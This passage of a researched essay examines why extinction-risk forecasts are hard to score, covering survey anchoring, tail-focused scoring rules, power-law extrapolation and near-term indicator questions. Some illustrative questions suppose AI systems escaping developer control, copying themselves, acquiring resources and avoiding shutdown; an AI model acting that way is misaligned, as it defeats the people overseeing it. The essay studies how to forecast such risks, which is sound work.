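titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay close to whatever number they have just seen. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after watching a roulette wheel stop at a high number. The lightning example may have pulled answers down in the same way. But titotal adds that percentages may be an anchor too, because the percentages people meet in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. The survey cannot show which of the two answers the respondents would have given without an anchor, if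 they had a definite belief at all.

It also cannot separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader thought the format mattered more, because "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high, so people who want to say "possible but extremely unlikely" choose very different numbers in the two formats. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed an experiment to test this. One group would see the lightning risk and other tiny chances as percentages, while another would see ordinary chances, such as a coin toss or a die roll, as odds. The second group should give lower estimates if the format matters more, and the first group should if the examples do.

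In a different follow-up, FRI removed the rarest events from its list of examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that was left. This suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. Karger thinks these respondents may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may have been trying to say that the risk is very low and picked the closest number on the list. In the second case, their answers are closer to a verbal description of the risk than to a probability estimate. Karger gives a similar example from a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said that she was an optimist and put it at about 15%.

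The survey's lower figure, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes together, is probably much too low, although that does not make 5% right. Both XPT groups put the risk of extinction from non-human causes alone at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. This was the one area where they had something close to a base rate, and their estimate is 600 times the survey's figure before counting any risk from AI or nuclear war.

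### Would experts move as far?

FRI had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or domain experts when Karger gave his interview in September 2024. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed considered views about the risks and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities than most educated people are.

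The reader who had raised the question agreed, but replied that large drops were still possible. Superforecasters' estimates might fall by a factor of a thousand and experts' by a factor of ten thousand, both far less than the public's did. Applied to the XPT's medians for extinction from AI, those factors would give about 3.8 in a million for the superforecasters and 3 in a million for the experts. The eightfold gap would disappear, and the superforecasters would be slightly more worried than the experts. The factors are invented, but nobody has the data to rule them out.

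The format probably does not explain all of the difference between the two groups, because both answered in the same one. They also agreed on asteroids and other natural hazards, so the experts do not give higher numbers for everything unlikely. The format is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use 1% or 6% as an actual probability, for example by multiplying it by the number of lives at stake.

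### Errors in the other direction

Most of these examples involve people who state numbers that are too high, but people also underestimate rare events. Avital Morris, in another post written with FRI, summarises earlier research as finding that people usually ignore very unlikely events or give them too little weight, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the answer. By this account, people surveyed about extinction would tend to overestimate the risk, though they otherwise live as if it were zero.

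People who judge rare risks from their own experience tend to underestimate them. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, someone who has lived beside it for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having seen it flood, and may conclude that it is safe. NASA's managers had seen 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger broke up, and their estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle was about 1,500 times lower than the rate of loss over the whole programme.

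Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an estimate too low. titotal describes how the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination at 2%, shortly after Trump had taken the lead in the polls. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, for a total chance of about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the later ones should rise. Silver later accepted that his figure had been much too low. Trump's win alone does not prove this, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but the reasoning was still faulty.

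Rodriguez also guessed too low when Karger asked her for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was less than one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that deadly allergies are probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved her estimate here, perhaps because she knew enough about both risks to rank them.

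Because the errors run both ways, dividing an estimate of extinction risk by a standard factor won't correct it. Morris mentions an argument from advocates of precaution that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower forecast as if it were the higher one. A commenter on the post objected that people who believe 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, while the reverse will rarely happen. That is plausible for people unused to such numbers, but the commenter offered no data, and the shuttle managers show that professionals can make the opposite mistake.

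### Testing ways of asking

FRI has proposed testing how well top forecasters can tell small probabilities apart. It would check whether they contradict themselves when judging very unlikely events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Karger and colleagues had suggested also using simulated worlds for training, so that people could practice estimating probabilities below 1% and telling systems that correct themselves from systems that can run out of control.

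Another proposal is to ask people to compare risks, such as whether extinction is more or less likely than death by lightning. The survey gives this idea a little support. Going by the medians, respondents put the risk from AI at 40% of the total when they answered in percentages and at half of it when they answered in odds. The ratio between the two risks was much more stable than the estimate of either one. But a comparison with lightning can only establish the size of an extinction estimate if people can judge which of two such different risks is greater, and they may have no better basis for that than for a percentage.

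Karger also described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares different ways of asking questions whose answers are known, such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up. He was also unsure whether thinking hard about such a question gives a more accurate answer than a quick guess.

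Forecasters have a base rate for deaths from lightning but not for extinction from AI. Karger hopes to move from the first kind of question to the second in stages, for example by asking how likely a random person is to be killed by lightning in 50 years' time, when technology may have changed the risk. Success on those questions would show which formats help people express what they know about rare events, but it would not give forecasters the knowledge they lack about extinction.

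## Do the statistical tests made for extreme events solve the problem?

Statisticians have built tools to help weather services, insurers and banks decide whose forecasts of extreme events to trust. They can identify a forecaster who is reliable on ordinary days but unreliable on the worst ones. But each tool needs many measurements of one quantity, such as millimetres of rain or a bank's daily losses, and few of the dangers that could end humanity have such a record.

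### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only by whether they predicted the disasters that happened rewards anyone who always predicts disaster.

Suppose ten storms approach a town and two of them flood it. Dora gives five of the storms, including the two that flood the town, a 40% chance of causing a flood, and gives the other five a 5% chance. Emil gives all ten a 90% chance.

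| Storms that count | Dora's Brier score | Emil's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The two that flooded the town | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| All ten | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Dora's 40% was accurate, because two of those five storms flooded the town, and Emil raised eight false alarms. Anyone who looks only at the two floods will conclude that Emil predicted them and Dora did not.

A forecaster who expects to be judged only after a flood does best by always saying 100%, since false alarms are not penalised. Extinction forecasts create the opposite incentive, to say 0%.

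Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes in which two-thirds of the variation was due to chance. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but added two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all the outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller over the highest 5% (1.61 against 2.12). When chance played a much smaller part, the better forecaster had the smaller error even on the extreme outcomes. Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes is therefore most misleading in fields where prediction is hard, such as economics and seismology.

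The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when they scored only the worst tenth of quarters. They also cite a study of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which those who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

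The remedy is to group forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave instead of by the outcome. Dora's five forecasts of 40% are a fair test of her calibration, unlike her forecasts for the two floods. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to make a calibrated forecaster seem to have underestimated the extremes.

### Scores that stress the tail

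A judge who cares mostly about extremes can still score every storm. Suppose that forecasters state the chance that the water will rise above each possible level. The threshold-weighted score adds up their Brier scores at all levels and gives the high ones more weight:

score = ∫ w(z) × (P(z) − o(z))² dz

P(z) is the stated probability that the water will rise above level z, o(z) is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and w(z) is the weight. A judge who cares only about floods above three metres sets w(z) to 0 below that level and to 1 above it.

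The score stays proper because the weight depends on the level, not on the outcome. Emil's alarms on the eight quiet storms now count against him too. In the simulation, a score that counted only levels in the top 5% gave the knowledgeable forecaster 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But a third forecaster, who stated the same long-run distribution every time, scored 0.019, so knowledge of the individual case barely improved the score.

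The score also has a serious weakness when the threshold is very high. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a fat-tailed distribution and compared two wrong forecasts, a thin-tailed distribution and an equal mixture of that distribution and the true one. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores favoured the mixture, which was the better forecast, less often and the thin-tailed forecast more often. If no outcome passes the threshold, the score depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to passing it, and the lowest probability scores best. A score that counted only death tolls close to the whole population would therefore always favour the lower estimate of extinction risk, as a direct score does.

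Weighting doesn't make up for scarce data either. Neyman and Pearson proved that when one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test is the likelihood ratio over all the outcomes, so ignoring the ordinary outcomes loses evidence. In the simulations, weighted scores rarely did better than unweighted ones at detecting the better forecast.

### What no score can settle

Scores cannot assess some properties of a distribution's tail, even with unlimited data. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves this for properties that describe the far end of the distribution, such as the tail exponent α and the largest possible value.

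A scoring function works for a property if the true value, and only the true value, gets the best expected score. Squared error does this for the average. The proof that nothing does it for the tail exponent goes as follows:

1. Take two distributions of war deaths, A with an exponent of 2 and B with the fatter tail of 0.5. Suppose that some score rewards the true exponent of each.
2. Mix them, so that a share λ of wars comes from B and the rest from A. However small λ is, B dominates among the very largest wars, so the mixture has B's exponent.
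3. The difference between the expected scores for answering "2" and "0.5" changes in a straight line as λ goes from 0 to 1. The answer 2 is better at λ = 0 and the answer 0.5 is better at λ = 1, so at some point in between they tie.
4. At that point the true exponent is 0.5, which should win outright. So no such score exists.

Asking forecasters for a whole distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true distribution is A, and a forecaster states A except that one war in a million comes from B. Under the log score, this forecaster's penalty is at most about one millionth per war, although the forecast has the wrong tail exponent and implies an infinite average death toll. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under any proper score, a forecast with too fat a tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues later proved that combining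 several scores does not help.

The result covers only what happens as events grow without limit, and it assumes that mixtures like this one are possible. An analyst who assumes an exact power law can estimate its exponent, but only because that assumption rules out B's one war in a million. The result does not cover the probability of passing a fixed threshold, which the Brier score can assess. The probability of extinction is of this kind, so the lack of outcomes, rather than this result, prevents anyone from scoring it well.

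Brehmer and Strokorb note that scores can often assess the quantities people need in practice, such as value at risk and expected shortfall. Banks use value at risk to set a loss that a portfolio should exceed on, say, only 1% of trading days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days, and a score can assess it together with value at risk. A supervisor can test a 1% level by counting the days on which losses exceed it. If that happens on 2% of days, the likelihood ratio favoring 2% over 1% will typically reach 20 to 1 after about 765 trading days, or three years. For a level meant to be exceeded on one day in 10,000 but exceeded twice that often, reaching the same ratio would take about 300 years.

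### Tail calibration

Calibration can also be checked in the tail alone. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks, which they repeat for higher and higher thresholds. For rainfall above 15 mm, they are:

- **Occurrence.** Count the days on which more than 15 mm fell and divide by the sum of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to this. The ratio should be close to 1. A higher ratio means that the forecaster underestimated the chance of heavy rain.
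- **Severity.** Look only at the days with more than 15 mm. The forecasts for those days also imply how far above 15 mm the rain was likely to go. Rain should pass the level that the forecaster gave a 10% chance, given more than 15 mm, on about 10% of those days, and likewise for every other percentage.

Tests of extreme-event forecasts need to check both how often the events happen and how severe they are. A forecaster could predict heavy rain on the right number of days and still badly underestimate how heavy it would be.

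The usual calibration check covers all outcomes together, so ordinary days dominate it. Allen and colleagues prove that a forecaster can pass this check and be miscalibrated in the tail, or the reverse. Even a forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is calibrated in the tail without knowing anything about tomorrow, much like the forecaster who always says 50%.

Their case study used 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain at 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model and assigned zero probability to more rain than the wettest run predicted. Their calibration was poor in the tail and worsened at higher thresholds. The researchers then corrected the forecasts with two statistical methods, one assuming that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, which has a thin tail, and the other using a generalised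 extreme value distribution, which allows a fatter tail.

Both corrections made the forecasts much better calibrated overall, and the logistic version was about 1% more accurate by the ordinary score. But its tail was too thin, and it clearly failed both the occurrence and severity checks at 10 mm and 15 mm. The extreme value version did far better on these checks. At 15 mm it easily passed the severity check but was borderline on occurrence, with a p-value of 0.04. These p-values assume that the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

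This is direct evidence that forecasts with a better overall record can be worse at predicting extremes. Showing this took a large dataset because the 15 mm threshold was roughly the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall, so about 400 of the 81,548 outcomes would have been above it.

### Yes-or-no warnings

Many official warnings are simply yes or no, with no probability attached. Finley's tornado forecasts were of this kind, and his critics' measures of his skill gave widely different results. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) addresses how such measures break down as events become rarer.

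They illustrate the problem with 6,266 measurements of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the threshold for heavy rain, the hit rate H (the share of heavy falls that the forecasts caught) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of other periods with a warning) both fell towards zero. Since most forecasters' figures end up there, they stop being useful for comparison. Ferro and Stephenson's main index instead measures how fast the hit rate falls relative to the false-alarm rate:

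index = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

Random warnings have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so they score 0, and a forecaster who catches every event scores 1. A service that catches 40% of events with a false-alarm rate of 1% scores about 0.67, and so does one that catches 16% of much rarer events with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Finley's hit rate of 55% and false-alarm rate of 2.6% give him roughly 0.72. The figure is rough because he forecast twice as many tornadoes as occurred, and the theory works best when the number of forecasts matches the number of events.

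The index can't be used for human extinction, because the hit rate is the share of past events that were forecast, and human extinction has never happened. It also doesn't distinguish a 1% forecast from a 6% forecast, since someone who had to answer "yes" or "no" would say "no" in both cases.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Insurers and engineers often need the probability of an event larger than any on record. They estimate it by fitting a curve to large past events and extending it. Extreme value theory gives a reason to use the generalised Pareto distribution as that curve. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the amounts by which outcomes exceed a threshold approaches this form as the threshold rises. Its shape parameter determines whether the tail falls off as a power law, falls off exponentially or stops at a maximum.

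For wars, the usual curve is a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) traces the idea to Lewis Fry Richardson, who found the pattern in wars from 1820 to 1945. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, estimates an exponent below 1 in every dataset and period he examined, which means that the largest wars determine the average loss. The exponent makes a big difference when the curve has to extend a long way:

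| Size relative to an event on record | Chance that such an event grows this large, α = 0.5 | The same chance, α = 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 1 in 10 | 1 in 25 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 100 | 1 in 631 | 6.3 |

The last row corresponds to going from a war that kills 800,000 people to one that kills all 8 billion. There is often too little data to tell the two exponents apart. With 100 events, an estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06, so 0.5 and 0.7 would both fit fairly well. Estimating the probability in the last row to within a factor of two would take about 250 events, even if the power law held exactly.

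A sixfold uncertainty is small compared with most disagreements about extinction, so extrapolation would be very useful if the curve were reliable that far. It mostly is for asteroids, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. Scientists can also check the curve by counting asteroids through telescopes, and the rate of impacts changes slowly. Even if the XPT's 0.004% estimate for natural extinction were six times too low, the risk would be only 0.024%.

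Extending the curve is much less safe for wars. Other fat-tailed distributions fit the record about as well as a power law and can give very different probabilities for wars much larger than any recorded. The way wars escalate can also change with their size. Civil wars, for example, tend to lose intensity once they become very large, while wars between states keep a persistent risk of escalating. The weapons have changed too. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, concludes that the likelihood of a large war between states has not changed over 200 years, despite the small number since 1945. But war sizes vary so much that a long quiet period can look like a trend when there is none, or hide a real one. The record is therefore weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons have changed the chance of the very worst wars.

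Epidemics also have a long record of deaths and, as Taleb and colleagues noted, a very fat tail. But that record comes from natural diseases. An engineered pathogen might spread and kill in ways that no natural one has, so we can't use past epidemics to estimate how fat the tail is for engineered pandemics. New technologies may have no smaller events to extrapolate from.

### Which dangers have enough data

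All of these methods need many observed values of one measurable quantity. Extrapolation also requires that the same process produce both the small events and the catastrophic ones.

| Danger | Quantity on record | Does the same process produce the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Size of impacts, and of objects in space | Largely yes |
| Supervolcanoes | Size of past eruptions | Probably, but the largest are few |
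| Natural epidemics | Deaths | Partly, since medicine and travel have changed |
| Wars between states | Deaths in battle | Doubtful since nuclear weapons |
| Engineered pathogens | Almost none | Unknown |
| AI | No common measure of damage | Unknown |

The tests for extreme events could therefore improve estimates for natural hazards, on which the XPT's two groups already agreed, but there is little or no data for applying them to AI and the other human-made dangers on which the groups disagree.

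## What kind of record could tell forecasters of extinction risk apart?

A record that could separate rival forecasters of extinction risk would need questions that resolve within a few years, that the rivals answer differently, and that bear on extinction. Questions about elections and gold prices don't bear on extinction, and statistical tests for extreme events lack data on human-made dangers. Researchers have proposed or partly built five kinds of record that might do better. Each relies on an untested assumption to connect the questions that can be scored to the risk of extinction.

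### A large shared set of tail questions

The most direct remedy is to ask rival forecasters the same few hundred low-probability questions about unrelated dangers, such as whether a given country will have a coup next year, a given reactor will have a serious accident, a given volcano will erupt, or a given city will have an outbreak of some disease. Most of the questions would resolve within a year, and comparing the forecasters' scores question by question would show who estimates small probabilities better.

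If the outcomes are independent, about 300 questions that pass without an event are enough to separate a forecaster who always says 1% from one who always says 0.01%. Separating 3% from 0.38%, the XPT's two figures for extinction from AI, takes about 113 such questions. Questions about rare events can also show who is good at telling the more likely ones from the less likely ones. Suppose half of the events have a 2% chance and half have a 0.02% chance. After about 460 questions, a forecaster who knows which are which will typically lead one who always says 1% by 20 to 1.

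These numbers grow if the events tend to happen together. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ. Then N questions tell us about as much about the average rate as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For events with a 1% chance, a correlation of 0.05 means that once one event in a group has happened, each of the others has about a 6% chance. A correlation of 0.2 raises that to about 21%.

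| Questions | Size of each group | Correlation within a group | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 0.05 | 207 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.2 | 107 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.05 | 87 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.2 | 28 |

If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, it would take 840 of them to provide as much information as 300 independent questions. At ten minutes each, that is 140 hours per forecaster. Mixing subjects keeps the groups small, since a coup in one country has little to do with a volcano in another. But an earthquake can wreck a reactor and start an outbreak, so the question writers would have to vary the places as well as the subjects.

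This assumes that people treat small probabilities in much the same way whatever the subject. The XPT gives this some support. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for the others. If part of that pattern comes from a habit of overestimating everything unlikely, the habit should also show up in forecasts about coups and volcanoes.

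However, forecasters can look up base rates for events like coups but not for AI destroying humanity. A bad result would therefore be more informative than a good one. Someone who says 1% for events that happen once in 10,000 trials has a fault that could easily affect an extinction estimate, while someone whose estimates are all accurate may only be good at finding base rates.

The XPT's first 38 resolved questions are the closest thing to a test so far, but far too few of them concern rare events to tell the forecasters apart. The Forecasting Research Institute lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

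### Steps on the way to catastrophe

Forecasters can also divide a catastrophe into steps and give a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Suppose forecasters A and B agree that extinction from AI would require three steps. First, developers build a system that can act on its own for months. Second, such a system escapes their control. Third, it kills everyone.

- A gives the steps 30%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 3%.
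- B gives them 20%, 10% and 19%, which multiply to 0.38%.

The first two steps can settle while people are still alive to score them.

| What happens | Chance according to A | Chance according to B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first step never happens | 70% | 80% | 1.14 to 1 for B |
| Only the first step happens | 24% | 18% | 1.33 to 1 for A |
| The first two steps happen | 6% | 2% | 3 to 1 for A |

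So the best available evidence would favour A by 3 to 1, and we would see it only if the world had already gone badly wrong. Both forecasters think it much more likely that the first step never happens, and that outcome would favour B only slightly.

A reader who trusted A and B equally at the start would put extinction at 1.7%, the average of their estimates. Once the first two steps have happened, A's estimate is 50% and B's is 19%. The odds are now 3 to 1 in A's favour, so the reader's weighted average is 42%. With equal weights it would be about 35%, so most of the rise comes from the events themselves, and the rest from learning who forecast them better.

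Nobody can score forecasts of the last step, and forecasters may disagree only about that step. Suppose forecaster C gives the first two steps the same probabilities as A but gives the third 6.3%. C's total is 0.38%, the same as B's, yet no outcome short of extinction could distinguish C from A. This design therefore assumes that whoever judges the early steps better also judges the last one better. It also assumes that the list of steps is complete, because nobody's total would include a catastrophe that took another route.

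*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) tested the general idea on ordinary questions about politics, products and sports. It compared people's direct forecasts with forecasts rebuilt from their answers to smaller questions. The rebuilt forecasts seemed to work better on difficult questions, and most of the methods seemed to work better for people who knew more about the subject. One of the four ways of rebuilding gave probabilities that were too extreme. The results modestly support breaking up hard questions, but the researchers could score forecasts of the final event as well as forecasts of the parts.

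Breaking a forecast into steps also helps show where two people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's chain of steps and filling in one's own probabilities. If A and B did this with each other's chains, they might find that one of them had left out a route to catastrophe, which comparing 3% with 0.38% would not reveal.

### Questions that both sides say would change their minds

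A near-term question is more useful if its answer would change people's estimates of extinction. In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed that tournaments use clusters of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that each sign adds new information. In their example, AI greatly disrupts white-collar jobs by about 2040, and experts had named three early warning signs of this in 2015.

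The institute then looked for questions of this kind about AI catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

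Participants in the project estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the economy or the population stayed at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. The skeptical group's median was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI.

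Participants met in pairs, one from each side, on moderated video calls, and argued on an online forum. They and the researchers came up with about 250 candidate questions, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Each participant spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising questions, and about an hour on each of four of them. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

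### What the best question would achieve

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report works through this question for a typical pair of participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

1. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.
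2. If METR found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. The gap would widen to about 30 points.
3. If it did not, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. The gap would narrow to about 19 points.
4. Blake thought the finding had a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%.
5. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, or one point less than at the start.

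Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that one of the best questions they found would reduce the gap to an expected 21.48 points, a drop of 1.2 points or about 5%. The plain average gives a slightly different figure, probably because they measure disagreement with log scores, but the reduction is still about 5%.

Most of that convergence would come from the abilities not appearing, in which case the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.8%. If the abilities did appear, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

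Forecasters with very low estimates also can't expect to change them much. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must also be 0.1%. So they can give their estimate at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Forecasters who put the risk this low will expect few near-term questions to change their minds, even if they are open to changing them.

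### Separating forecasters and moving estimates

The question that best distinguishes two groups' forecasting ability may provide no evidence about extinction. The odds below come from the two groups' medians. The last two columns show each group's median estimate of catastrophe, first if the event happens and then if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned and skeptical | Odds for the concerned if it happens | Odds for the skeptical if it does not | Concerned estimate | Skeptical estimate |
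|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% and 10% | 8 | 4.5 | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% and 1% | 25 | 1.3 | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for at least a year | 11.5% and 2% | 5.8 | 1.1 | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% and 3% | 6.7 | 1.2 | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

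The question about testing would compare the two groups of forecasters very well, because it would favour one of them by at least 4.5 to 1 whatever happened. But the median participant in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of catastrophe. The other questions would change at least one group's estimate, but they would favour the concerned group strongly if the event happened and the skeptical group only slightly if it did not.

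Each group's most informative near-term question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were AI safety researchers. The skeptical group's question was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal surprising new information. But a change would tell the groups apart only if that information became public, since each side could otherwise discount the people the other trusts. The question about the researchers was also the one expected to widen the gap between the groups most.

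Some of the disagreement is about events too far away for any question that resolves by 2030 to settle. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the skeptical group's was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years.

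### Conditional trees and the questions due in 2030

The questions in that project may not have been the best ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of extinction from AI. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters with superforecaster records said how each outcome would change their own estimates.

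The researchers scored each question by how much a rater expected to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what the rater would learn from being told for certain whether AI would cause extinction. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best interview questions, which scored 3.55%, asks whether AI systems will take some drastic administrative action against a population by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

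Nine times a very small number is still small. The measure also depends on how eight mostly skeptical people predicted they would react, and they thought about many of the questions only briefly. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with the question about extinction.

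The XPT questions due in 2030 vary in how well they can separate the domain experts from the superforecasters. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions can't separate the groups. Both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so they will be about equally right or wrong.

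Even if one side proves clearly right about AI in 2030, it could still be wrong about the risk by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether people should then trust that side's estimate for 2100, and if so how much, but leaves the question open.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

A record does not have to wait for the future. In a method that Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, an analyst tests experts with "seed questions" from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. The experts' answers to the seed questions then determine how much weight each of them gets on the question that matters. This method, known as the classical model, works as follows:

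1. For each seed question, such as how much gas a volcano released on some day, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.
2. The analyst counts the share of true answers that fell into each of these four ranges and calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s/p). N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in a range and p is the share there should have been.
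3. A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom converts this number into a probability, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. This is the expert's calibration score.
4. The analyst multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

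Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, one true answer falls below her low value, four fall between her low and middle values, five between her middle and high values, and none above her high value. Her calibration score is 0.68. For the second, the counts are three, two, three and two, so half of the true answers fall outside his ranges, and his score is 0.014. Even if his ranges are narrow enough to give him twice her information score, she gets 96% of their combined weight.

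Analysts have used structured expert judgment on practical problems with scarce data. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* cites examples such as the World Health Organization's estimates of how much disease comes from food and work on volcanic eruptions at Montserrat.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights improve on a plain average of the experts' judgments. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that early comparisons tested the method on the same seed questions that had set the weights. When he tested it on questions left out of the weighting, its advantage was no longer clear. Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in 2017 by analysing 33 later studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than the plain average in 26 of the studies. It was much more precise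 but somewhat less well calibrated. This is reasonable evidence that seed questions identify useful experts within one field, though Cooke invented the method.

For extinction, the seed questions would have to come from a field that is hard to forecast for similar reasons. Analysts could ask AI experts about test scores, or biologists about laboratory accidents. But the choice of field could decide the result, since one group did better on the XPT's AI questions and another on its climate questions.

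The method also tests only the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so it never checks anything rarer than 1 in 20. Asking for the 99.9th percentile would not help much, because the true answer would exceed even a perfect expert's estimate only about once in 1,000 questions. Good scores on seed questions, like the superforecasters' record, would show skill in the middle of the range but not in the tail.

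### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the institute used in the XPT for forecasts about years after 2030, replaces the missing outcome with other people's judgments. In the basic version that Karger and colleagues describe, organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can compare the predictions as soon as both teams have answered, without waiting until 2100.

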